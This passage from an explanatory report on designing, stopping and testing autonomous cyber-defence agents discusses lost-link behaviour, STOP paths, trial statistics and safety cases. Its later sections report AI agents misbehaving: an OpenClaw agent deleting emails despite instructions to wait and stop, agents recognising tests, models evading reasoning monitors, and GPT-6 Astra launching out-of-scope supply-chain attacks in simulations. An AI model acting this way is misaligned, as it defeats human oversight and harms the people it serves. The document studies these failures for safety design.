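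The agent must also detect which link has failed. If the office rents its language model over the internet, the same fault may cut the agent off from both the operator and the model. The NATO workshop report by Kott and colleagues warns that losing the connection would severely impair agents that rely on remote computation. The fallback must therefore be an ordinary program that runs on a computer in the office.

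### Self-destruction or work under radio silence

Tyugu's suggestion that agents destroy themselves after a long silence makes sense for a weapon in an opponent's network, where nobody friendly can remove it. But it also lets the opponent get rid of the agents by blocking their commands for long enough, without having to forge a message or steal a key.

The NATO group planned for an agent on a friendly vehicle whose communications the enemy may jam. An attack is therefore likely to coincide with a loss of contact, and an agent that shut down when it lost contact would leave the vehicle undefended during the attack. The reference architecture by Kott and colleagues requires the agent to work without an outside controller, and without other agents if necessary. A later overview, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), adds that the agent should not rely on an outside source even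 to start operating.

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019) illustrates lost contact with an invented timeline. An agent that guards a device such as a phone detects a hostile agent and gets no reply from its command node. Seconds later it requests information from two neighbouring agents. When it cannot reach them either, it blocks or redirects the hostile agent's communication on its own.

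Carrying on after losing contact is tolerable here partly because the rules of engagement confine destructive actions to the agent's own computer. A weapon that can spread through an opponent's network has no such natural limit. As in the NATO case, the office agent guards machines its owner controls, but leaving an office unguarded on a quiet night does far less harm than leaving a vehicle unguarded in combat might.

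Some limits work without contact. Stuxnet's makers set it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. In the office, the agent's permission to carry out further isolations ends at 07:00, whether or not it has heard from anyone.

### Four levels of interaction

The four levels in the workshop report tie the agent's freedom to emission control, the military rules on what a unit may transmit. Under some of these rules a vehicle can receive orders but must not answer. The office could apply the levels as follows:

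| Level and office example | Contact both ways | The agent can receive but not send | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex: slow a machine that contacts 50 others within a minute | Acts, then reports | Acts and stores the report | Acts and stores the report |
| Prepared routine: isolate a machine that two independent sources flag | The operator can order the action or override the default | The operator can do the same, but cannot see the result | Follows the default, which the operator knows in advance |
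| Joint procedure: isolate the payroll machine | Waits until the accounts department says the run has finished | Acts if word arrives | Waits |
| Delegation: remove malicious software from a machine | Reports that it cannot do this and asks a technician | Cannot ask | Cannot ask |

Delegation fails when the agent cannot send messages, and joint procedures fail when it cannot receive them. Reflexes and prepared routines still work without any communication, so the designers must settle their details beforehand. The workshop report's example of a joint procedure is using satellite data to aim a missile at a target beyond the horizon. The agent's own sensors cannot supply this data, and no default would be an acceptable substitute.

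Waiting is also risky. If malicious software reaches the payroll machine while the line is down, the agent will leave that machine connected. The office could let the agent slow the machine in the meantime, but this might delay payroll. Kott and colleagues consider it debatable whether autonomous agents are worth their cost on an unreliable network if they need a stable link to decide quickly.

The workshop's rule that the operator cannot override reflexes would be a mistake in the office, where a faulty traffic counter could slow all 200 workstations. STOP should end the reflexes as well.

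### How long to wait

The agent needs a rule for deciding when it has lost contact. Suppose the console sends a signal every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day, and the agent treats contact as lost after a set number of misses in a row. Suppose also that the network loses each signal independently with probability 0.1.

If the agent triggers after three misses, a false trigger occurs when one signal arrives and the next three do not. The probability of this sequence starting at any given signal is 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009, which gives about 8 false triggers a day. If the agent waits for six misses, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1⁶, which gives about one false trigger every 129 days, but the agent then takes up to 60 seconds to notice a real break instead of 30.

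This result does not hold when losses come in bursts. Suppose the network still loses a tenth of all signals, but after losing one it loses the next with probability 0.7. A burst ends after 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 per cent of all signals, so there are about 259 bursts a day. Of these, 49 per cent (0.7²) last at least three signals and 17 per cent (0.7⁵) last at least six.

| Misses before the agent acts | Longest time to notice a real break | False triggers, independent losses | False triggers, losses in bursts |
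|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 8 a day | 127 a day |
| 6 | 1 minute | 1 in 129 days | 44 a day |
| 30 | 5 minutes | Practically none | 1 in 120 days |

Both columns have the same average loss, so a designer who knows only that the network loses 10 per cent of signals cannot choose a sensible timeout. Somebody has to record how long the gaps last on the real link, preferably for several weeks.

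A second data link helps if it fails at different times from the first. A Pentagon test report on the Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, found that both the primary and secondary links dropped out unexpectedly, even in ideal conditions (quoted in UAS Vision). According to Breaking Defense (2011), the Navy officers responsible for the aircraft rejected much of the report.

The right timeout also depends on what the agent does when the timeout expires. A US Air Force plan for the Shadow drone has two stages. After 15 seconds without a link, the drone flies to a holding point and circles. If the link is still down after an hour, the drone stops its engine and comes down by parachute. A false alarm at the first stage causes only a short detour, so the drone can react quickly. The long second timeout makes it unlikely that a brief fault will end the flight.

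The office could respond to lost contact in three stages. After 30 seconds the agent tries a second route to the console, after five minutes it narrows its permissions, and after an hour it calls a technician over the mobile network. Contact should count as restored only after several signals in a row, or the agent would keep switching between sets of permissions on a poor link. The agent should then report what it did while out of contact, and regain its full permissions when the operator agrees.

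The contact signals need message numbers and authentication codes as much as the commands do. Otherwise an attacker could cut off the operator and replay recorded signals, and the agent would carry on with full permissions. Even a genuine signal shows only that the console is running, and the operator may be away from it.

### A drone that flew the wrong way

On 2 August 2010, a Fire Scout lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base if this happened, but it veered northwest, away from the base (FlightGlobal, 2010). ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) reports that it flew out of control for roughly 30 minutes and 23 miles, into restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman told CBS News that the aircraft was still about 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control by switching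 to another ground station.

The Navy said that a software anomaly had let the Fire Scout depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a command apparently arrived just as the aircraft was about to begin its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine.

If this account is right, returning to base was a reasonable choice, and the fault was in the switch between modes. A stray command should not cancel a lost-link routine, which should end only on an explicit order to resume, sent over a link that has already delivered several signals in a row. A model checker could find this kind of fault if the designers let a command arrive at any step of the routine, much as Havelund's group found the timing error in Remote Agent.

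Two other design choices worked. The second ground station gave the operators another way to reach the aircraft, and the Fire Scout's transponder signalled to air traffic control that the aircraft had lost communications. The office agent's call to the technician serves the same purpose, provided it does not use the failed line.

### Voyager 2 and the antenna

An agent can also lose contact by carrying out a command exactly. On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands caused the space probe Voyager 2 to point its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The probe could no longer receive commands, and its data no longer reached Earth. Pasadena Now reported that the probe resets its orientation several times a year, and that the next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake.

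NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) describes how the agency restored contact sooner. Its station in Canberra, Australia, sent an interstellar "shout" commanding the probe to turn its antenna back to Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and controllers had to wait 37 hours after sending it to learn whether it had worked. NASA regained contact on 4 August.

Here the checks failed before NASA sent the commands. Neither a readback nor authentication would necessarily have helped, because the probe received what the controllers had sent. The scheduled reset was the good design choice, although NASA did not need it in the end. It required no contact, limited the expected silence to less than three months, and meant that NASA would not have lost the probe if the shout had failed.

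The office can lose contact in the same way. If the operator's console runs on workstation 88 and somebody sends ISOLATE 88, the agent closes the port the operator would need to send RELEASE. Some network equipment guards against such mistakes by restoring its old settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones within a few minutes. In the office, this could reconnect an infected machine, so a second console on another port is safer.

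### The inbox that would not stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox it lost the instruction to wait during compaction and began deleting emails. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

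The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. According to the database, the agent attempted to delete emails, but TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200. Both accounts are based on what Yue reported.

The trouble began when the agent lost the instruction, and the lack of a working remote stop made it worse. Yue's messages apparently reached the agent as more text to interpret, and she could control it only from the computer itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If so, a stop command existed, but she could not use it in the emergency because she did not know the exact word. A stop control should be a labelled button that the operator has practised using.

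### A path for STOP outside the model

A language model cannot act on a new message until the harness includes it in the model's input, which may be several actions later. Even then, the model's task may affect whether it complies. A STOP command should therefore bypass the model.

In the office, a small separate program called the supervisor receives STOP. It ends the agent's process and sets the network switch to block any order that carries the agent's credentials. The switch blocks those orders even if the process keeps running. As a last resort, a technician can unplug the agent's server. The Register mentions a Reaper drone over Afghanistan that a crewed fighter had to shoot down because its operators could not regain control.

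Kott and colleagues also mention restricting an agent so that it can act only with continued input from a person. The switch might accept the agent's orders only while the agent holds a permit that the console renews every minute. The operator can then stop the agent by letting the permit lapse, even if no STOP can get through. But every loss of contact also stops the agent, so this method suits an agent that deletes emails better than one that must defend a vehicle whose communications are jammed.

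STOP takes precedence over every queued command. It also cancels every command with a lower number, for all 200 workstations, because an ISOLATE that arrives late could otherwise set the system working again. One of the cancelled commands may have been an urgent ISOLATE, so the console should list every command not confirmed as complete so that a technician can deal with it by hand.

The two-minute expiry time is less suitable for STOP than for other commands, because the supervisor could refuse a genuine STOP if the clocks disagree. The supervisor can instead accept any authenticated STOP with a higher number than the last one before the most recent restart, so an old copy cannot halt the agent again.

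STOP must also be idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. A button that alternates between stop and start would be dangerous, because an operator who got no answer would press it again and restart the agent. The six commands deliberately include no START, so that somebody has to restart the agent at its server after finding out why it had to stop.

### Half-finished actions and the safe state

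STOP may arrive in the middle of an action, so designers have to decide for each kind of action whether the supervisor finishes it, reverses it or leaves it partly done.

| Action in progress | What the supervisor does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OBSERVE | Ends the scan and keeps the record | Nothing on the network has changed |
| ISOLATE, with the wired port closed but the wireless connection open | Finishes it | A half-isolated machine can still spread an infection |
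| RELEASE, with the speed limit lifted but the port still closed | Leaves the port closed | The machine may be infected |
| LIMIT | Leaves the limit until its time is up | The switch keeps the time, so the agent is not needed |

Letting the supervisor finish an ISOLATE gives it a little power to act on its own, which the designers should restrict to actions that take a few seconds. Other actions cannot be reversed. An email agent should move messages to a folder from which the user can recover them, instead of deleting them, and should work in small batches so that a STOP between two batches limits the damage.

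The confirmation should come from the supervisor, because an agent that has gone wrong may report that it has stopped when it has not. "STOP received" and "agent stopped" are separate replies. The supervisor sends "agent stopped" only when the process has ended and the switch confirms that it now rejects the agent's orders. If this reply does not arrive within ten seconds, the operator should call the technician to the server.

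Stopping the agent does not necessarily keep the office safe. If STOP reopened every port, workstations 17, 42 and 96 would rejoin the network while still infected, but if it closed every port, nobody could work. The safest choice is to leave the ports as they are, let the speed limits expire, and keep the ordinary virus scanners running. This is safe only for a limited time, because new infections can spread more easily and clean machines may remain cut off. A person therefore has to take over.

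Some systems have no safe state in which to stop. A missile that leaves its course may have to destroy itself, which makes the stop command itself a hazard. NASA (2001) recorded a case in which a Strategic Target System missile was flying normally until an inadvertent destruct action destroyed it about 55 seconds into the flight. Controllers were transferring command of its termination receiver from a ground transmitter to an aircraft at the time. According to HeliHub (2011), the Pentagon's report on the Fire Scout warned that a tap of the space bar could start the self-destruct sequence.

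A harmless STOP should take one press, but a destructive one, including Tyugu's forced destruction of agents, should take two separate, deliberate actions. In the office, STOP should not delete the agent or its records, because that would remove the evidence of what went wrong.

### Stopping many agents at once

Tyugu's emergency messages would use multicast, in which one message goes to a whole group of agents. Suppose a company has 50 agents, and each independently misses a message with probability 0.1. The chance that all 50 receive a single STOP is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, and on average five agents miss it and carry on. Sending it three times raises the chance that all 50 receive it to 95 per cent, and sending it six times raises it to 99.995 per cent. Bursts of message loss make these figures too optimistic, because rapid repeats may all fall into the same gap.

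To verify that a STOP command has reached every agent, the console needs a complete list of agents and a confirmation from each. The list can change during an incident. For instance, the NATO architecture allows an agent to copy itself to another friendly computer under exceptional conditions. Switches that reject all orders from agents, listed or not, protect the network from an agent that did not receive the command.

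An attacker who can forge a STOP can switch off the office's whole defence with one message. A secret key shared by all 50 agents protects poorly against this, because an attacker who breaks into one agent can use its key to send a valid STOP to the other 49. A digital signature solves the problem because the operator's console signs each STOP with a private key, and the agents hold only a public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.

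Stronger authentication can also keep out the legitimate operator. If the console fails and nobody can reach the private key, nobody can send a genuine STOP. The office should keep a second signing key in a safe and a physical switch in the server room, where only people who can unlock the door can use it. Every STOP should also trigger a call to the operator's phone. An operator who did not send it then knows that an attack may be under way and that the workstations have no agent guarding them.

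## Testing the agent and deciding whether it is fit to use

A working STOP limits the damage an agent can do, but somebody still has to decide whether to switch the agent on. Tyugu doubted that formal methods could make that decision in practice.

### Why a proof of safety is hard to get

A proof covers only what the model contains. An agent in an opponent's network, the case Tyugu considered, will encounter software that its designers have never seen and that the opponent may have installed to deceive it.

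Testers also cannot try every possible input, because a 20-word order drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁸⁰ forms. If the agent follows written rules, the designer can treat most of these forms as equivalent, because the rules depend on only a few facts. Nobody knows how to group a language model's inputs this way, and Ji and colleagues found that leaving out one detail of a command can change what the agent does.

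It is often hard even to state what the proof should establish. The office wants to know that the agent never isolates a clean machine, but the checker has access only to scans, not to the machine's true condition. A designer could prove that the agent never isolates a machine with a clean scan less than an hour old. That rule would be harmful when the scanner misses a new infection and the switch records it spreading, because the agent still couldn't isolate the machine.

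These are strong reasons to doubt any proof that an agent is safe in general. Narrower claims about its decisions are easier to prove.

### Proving what an agent will decide

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed a method for verifying agents whose decisions follow written rules. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), they separate the part of a system that makes decisions from the part that controls physical movement, and verify only the decisions. Their model checker, AJPF, runs the agent's program with the different information it could receive from outside.

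In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues used AJPF to check an agent for unmanned aircraft against a few of Britain's rules of the air. One rule forbids an aircraft to taxi at an aerodrome without permission. For this rule, they checked that the agent never taxis unless it believes it has permission. An agent that passes this check can still break the rule if it mishears the control tower.

A version of the office agent could decide about each workstation from five yes-or-no beliefs: the operator has ordered its isolation, the scanner flags it, the switch flags it, the wiring check has passed, and it is the payroll machine. Its rules, in order, are:

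- If the operator has ordered it, isolate the machine.
- If the scanner and the switch both flag the machine and the wiring check has passed, isolate it.
- If at least one of them flags the machine and no earlier rule applies, slow it.

The property to check is that the agent never isolates the payroll machine without an order. Five true-or-false beliefs give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The checker finds one that violates the property, in which both sources flag the payroll machine, the wiring check has passed and there is no order. Adding "and it is not the payroll machine" to the second rule removes the violation.

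The repaired agent slows the payroll machine in that situation, so payroll may still finish too late. The proof also assumes that the agent correctly identifies the payroll machine, that the switch carries out the agent's orders, and that nothing else in the program can close a port.

Dennis and colleagues leave out continuous control, so their method would not detect that an aircraft turns too slowly to carry out a correct decision. They also describe the checking as very slow.

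*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) simplifies the agent to make it easier to verify. The decisions of its "limited instruction set agent" can be modelled as a discrete-time Markov chain, in which each move between states has a fixed probability. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can then calculate how likely a bad outcome is. The proof that such a model suffices assumes that the results of the agent's actions and the events it senses are independent. To verify the agent in use, the designer must also model its surroundings and its human operator.

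Suppose the scanner wrongly flags a clean workstation with probability 0.01 each hour, and the agent responds by slowing the machine. An hour later, the switch wrongly confirms the flag with probability 0.05, and the agent isolates the machine. If the switch does not confirm the flag, the agent stops slowing the machine. Over a 14-hour night, a clean machine has a 0.64 per cent chance of being isolated, so an office with 200 clean machines would lose about 1.3 of them on an average night. If the switch repeats half of the scanner's mistakes, the number rises to about 13. These results depend on the probabilities being accurate, so somebody has to measure them on the real network.

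### Checking each action instead of the agent

Dennis and colleagues named a further research goal of guaranteeing that an agent stays within certain bounds whatever new plans it learns. A runtime check offers a limited form of this guarantee. A small program outside the agent tests each action against written rules before the action takes effect. The designers verify this program but not the agent.

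In the office, the check could consider the kind of action (four possibilities), whether the machine is registered, whether it is the payroll machine, whether the operator ordered the action, whether two sources agree, and how many machines the agent has isolated in the past hour (0 to 6). This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 7 = 448 combinations, which are few enough to test in full and would stay the same if the language model were replaced.

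The agent must have no way to operate the switch except through the check, and the check must receive correct facts. Its rules must also be correct, unlike the parachute formula that Amorim and colleagues published with the altitude condition reversed.

In 2025, researchers at Singapore Management University described AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to test, and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by code-running agents and all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, and its checks took only milliseconds.

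When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household tasks, about 96 per cent of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. A designer can therefore use a language model to draft rules, but somebody who knows the system must look for any the model has missed.

Delay is seldom the main drawback of a safeguard. The MAVLink monitor by Amorim and colleagues added negligible delay, whereas an agent protected by CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected one.

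Suppose the office agent attempts 2,000 actions in a night, of which 10 are harmful. A check stops 90 per cent of the harmful actions but also wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others, so it lets one harmful action through and blocks about 20 useful ones. Reviewing the 29 blocked actions at two minutes each would take the operator almost an hour. Loosening the rules would save time but let more harmful actions through.

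### Harm from permitted actions

Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. The office caps isolations at six per hour but allows the agent to slow any workstation to 10 per cent of its normal speed for eight hours. An agent that does this to all 200 workstations stops most of the office's work without isolating any of them.

The check can prevent this by also counting slowed machines, but then it needs a memory, and its designers must know which sequences to look for. With four kinds of action and 200 workstations, there are 800 possible actions, ignoring their details, and 512 million sequences of three, which is too many to review individually. The hazard analysis (STPA) helps because it starts from losses, such as staff being unable to work, and leads to a limit on the total disruption from any combination of actions.

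A runtime check also cannot make the agent act. An agent that ignores a real infection passes every check because it attempts nothing forbidden. The office can discover this failure only by testing the agent.

### Six tests for the office agent

The tests run on a copy of the network with 200 simulated workstations. A program reads the outcome from the simulated switch, because an agent may report an isolation that never happened. The office must choose the times and percentages in the table before it sees any results.

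| Test | What the testers do | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded commands | Keep the command fields the same and state the purpose in 25 different ways | It stays within the limits in every run and chooses the same machines in at least 95 per cent of runs |
| Conflicting commands | Send ISOLATE and RELEASE for one machine a second apart; name a machine that does not fit the stated purpose; send STOP during other work | The newer valid command prevails, the agent queries the mismatch, and STOP always takes effect |
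| Lost and delayed messages | Drop, duplicate and reorder messages, and delay some by ten minutes | Each port ends in the state set by the newest valid command, and no expired command takes effect |
| False sensor data | Have the scanner flag 60 clean machines; swap two entries in the wiring table | It isolates no machine on the scanner's word alone and none while the wiring check is failing |
| Long tasks | Run a 14-hour night with at least ten compactions, then infect the payroll machine | It never isolates payroll without an order, and its extra permissions end at 07:00 |
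| Silence | Cut the link at random moments, including halfway through an ISOLATE | It narrows its permissions after five minutes and calls a technician after an hour |

An agent that did nothing would meet many of the criteria in this table. The testers should therefore add a real infection to a fifth of the runs and require the agent to contain it within five minutes in at least 95 per cent of those runs. Both the scanner and the switch must be able to detect the infection, or this criterion would contradict the rule against isolating a machine on evidence from only one source.

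Long test runs are necessary because short ones can misrepresent what an agent can do. AISI found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing resources changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

Testers should run the procedure with the runtime check, to measure the system the office will use, and again without it, to see how often the agent attempts forbidden actions that the check would block. If the agent attempts a forbidden action in 1 per cent of trials and the check misses 1 per cent of attempts, a forbidden action gets through once in 10,000 trials, provided the two failures are independent. They are not independent if the agent and the check both rely on a register with the wrong entry for payroll, because that error will make both fail together.

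### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the agent fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the testers cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so this rate is about 3/n.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the office needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 would pass that test only 5 per cent of the time.

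If one trial fails, the same claim requires about 4,740 trials in total. The team must choose the plan in advance. Suppose it plans 3,000 trials but adds another 1,740 whenever exactly one fails. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, because it can still pass after one failure.

How long this takes depends on the test. If a trial of STOP takes ten seconds, 3,000 trials take just over eight hours. But 3,000 nights of 14 hours would take 4.8 years on one simulated network, or 35 days on 50 copies running in parallel. Five hundred nights without a failure support only the claim that failures occur on less than 0.6 per cent of nights, or about one in 167.

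The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per night. If the agent fails once in 1,000 actions and takes 100 actions a night, it has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one failure each night. If a language model grades the results and misses a tenth of the failures, the office needs about 3,330 apparently clean trials, instead of 3,000, to support the same claim.

### Conditions that change after the test

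The formula assumes that the trials resemble later use. Suppose the agent fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary nights but on 1 in 20 nights when all the machines download the monthly update. If the testers simulate only ordinary nights, the agent will probably pass all 3,000 trials. If one night in 30 is an update night, its actual failure rate is about 1.8 in 1,000, almost double the rate the test appeared to rule out.

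Repeating one scenario 3,000 times also helps little, because it shows how reliably the agent handles that scenario but little about how it handles others. An attacker can also choose the conditions. If one wording in 10,000 makes the agent release an infected machine, random tests may miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The office should therefore have people search deliberately for failures, and report their results separately from the random trials. It should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, prompts or tools.

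### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment with an OpenClaw agent in a closed test environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Suppose the office agent passes 3,000 trials but recognises 2,850 of them as tests. Only the other 150 are evidence of how it behaves when it believes its actions are real. They support a claim that its failure rate is below 2 per cent, whereas all 3,000 would have supported a claim of below 0.1 per cent. In practice, the testers will not know how many trials the agent recognised. They can look for signs in its written reasoning, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

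OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its flagship model, uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

An agent that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. Some of Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The office can make the test network more like the real one by copying its machine names, traffic and working hours. It can also run the agent on the real network for several weeks with its orders to the switch disabled, and compare the agent's intended actions with what a technician would have done. This shadow operation exposes the agent to real conditions, but the agent does not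 encounter the consequences of its own actions.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they depend on. During runs in July, AISI's agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

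The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so they measured the model's own tendencies rather than the behaviour of the protected product.

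A team that ran only a few tests could easily have missed the problem in the older model. At its attack rate of 6.3 per cent, the team would see no attack in ten runs 52 per cent of the time, and would need 47 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At Astra's rate, the team would see at least one attack in ten runs 97 per cent of the time.

In OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because a model can break fewer rules overall and still commit one serious violation more often. AISI's figure is more relevant than an overall average for an office whose main fear is an agent attacking a supplier.

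Even for one model, the figure depends on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of AISI's cyber tests, where cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal. That is twice its rate in the supply-chain simulation, but the two tests count different things. AISI found that every model it tested cheated at least sometimes, so a buyer cannot avoid the problem by choosing another supplier.

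Monitoring may not catch the problems that testing misses. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade programs that monitor their written reasoning. This evidence comes largely from tests in which the researchers told the models to evade the monitor, and the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The finding is still a reason not to approve an agent on the basis of such monitoring alone.

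A few weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reportedly shelved the public release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. To judge whether the two decisions were consistent, an outsider would need to know what failure rate OpenAI was prepared to accept for each model and what safeguards it relied on.

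### From test results to a decision

A safety case sets out this reasoning. AISI uses the term for an organised argument that a system is safe in a specific setting, either during training or in use. The argument consists of a claim broken into smaller claims, with the evidence and assumptions for each.

For AI systems as capable in cyber security as Astra, OpenAI says that safeguards must cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The office's case needs the same two parts, since an attacker could send a forged command and the agent could exceed its scope unprompted. Its main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to guard these 200 workstations for six months, with an operator on call. Part of the argument could look like this:

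| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent contains most infections quickly | It contained detectable test infections within five minutes in at least 95 per cent of runs | A new infection that neither the scanner nor the switch detects |
| The agent does not cut off payroll without an order | 500 simulated nights without a failure, and a rule in the switch that blocks the action | A wrong hardware identifier in the register |
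| The agent stops when told to | A checked STOP protocol and 3,000 successful trials | A copy of the agent running on a computer where STOP does not reach it |

Some claims do not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. AISI has published a template for "inability" arguments, which are arguments that a system lacks the capability to cause a certain kind of harm. In the office, the designers can argue that the agent cannot delete customer files because its credentials do not give it access to them. This argument is stronger than one based on 3,000 refusals, provided that the agent cannot obtain other credentials.

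Suppose the agent passes everything except the false-sensor test, in which it isolates machines based on the scanner's report alone in 4 of 500 trials. The observed failure rate is 0.8 per cent, and with 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.8 per cent. The office can change the agent and repeat the tests, or withdraw the agent's permission to isolate machines without an order. Withdrawing permission would let the office make a narrower claim about the agent, which the existing evidence may already support, but the agent would respond more slowly at night.

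Someone who did not build the agent and who is accountable for the office's losses should decide whether it is fit to use. The approval should also state when it ends, for example if the model changes or the agent isolates payroll without an order.

A safety case can mislead if its writers already assume that the system is safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. The office should therefore pay an outsider to look for the safety case's weakest assumption before anyone signs it.

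### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has a formal process for deciding whether to develop and use autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic tests, including analysis of unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. The evidence must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or request further input from the operator. After changes to the system, including changes from machine learning, testers must check that its safety features still work.

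The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the original 2012 edition already listed degraded communications among the causes of failure, along with human error, coding errors and cyber attacks. The rule on lost contact applies to semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that these weapons may engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an unmanned platform and communications fail, it must not select new targets for itself.

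The office's plan for silence is looser in that the agent may still choose which machines to slow, but stricter in that it may no longer isolate any. This suits an office because slowing a clean machine is easy to undo, unlike a missile strike.

The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and it never requires a "human in the loop", as *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains. A proposed autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials unless it qualifies for an exemption. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2023 edition added a flowchart of the decisions in this review and a working group to oversee it, but no major new limits. The directive exempts cyber weapons, so it does not cover the kind of agent that Tyugu wrote about.

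Official guidance also needs people to apply it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress. The auditors asked officials from ten military AI projects about a separate set of principles from 2021, which encourage monitoring during use. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the ten were a small sample of more than 300. But the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, so project teams had few people to ask.

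The directive may soon change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days. The new version was still not public at the end of September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on reporting by the *Washington Post*. The article also reports that, at UN negotiations in Geneva that month, the United States and Russia succeeded in removing from a draft international agreement a requirement that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely.
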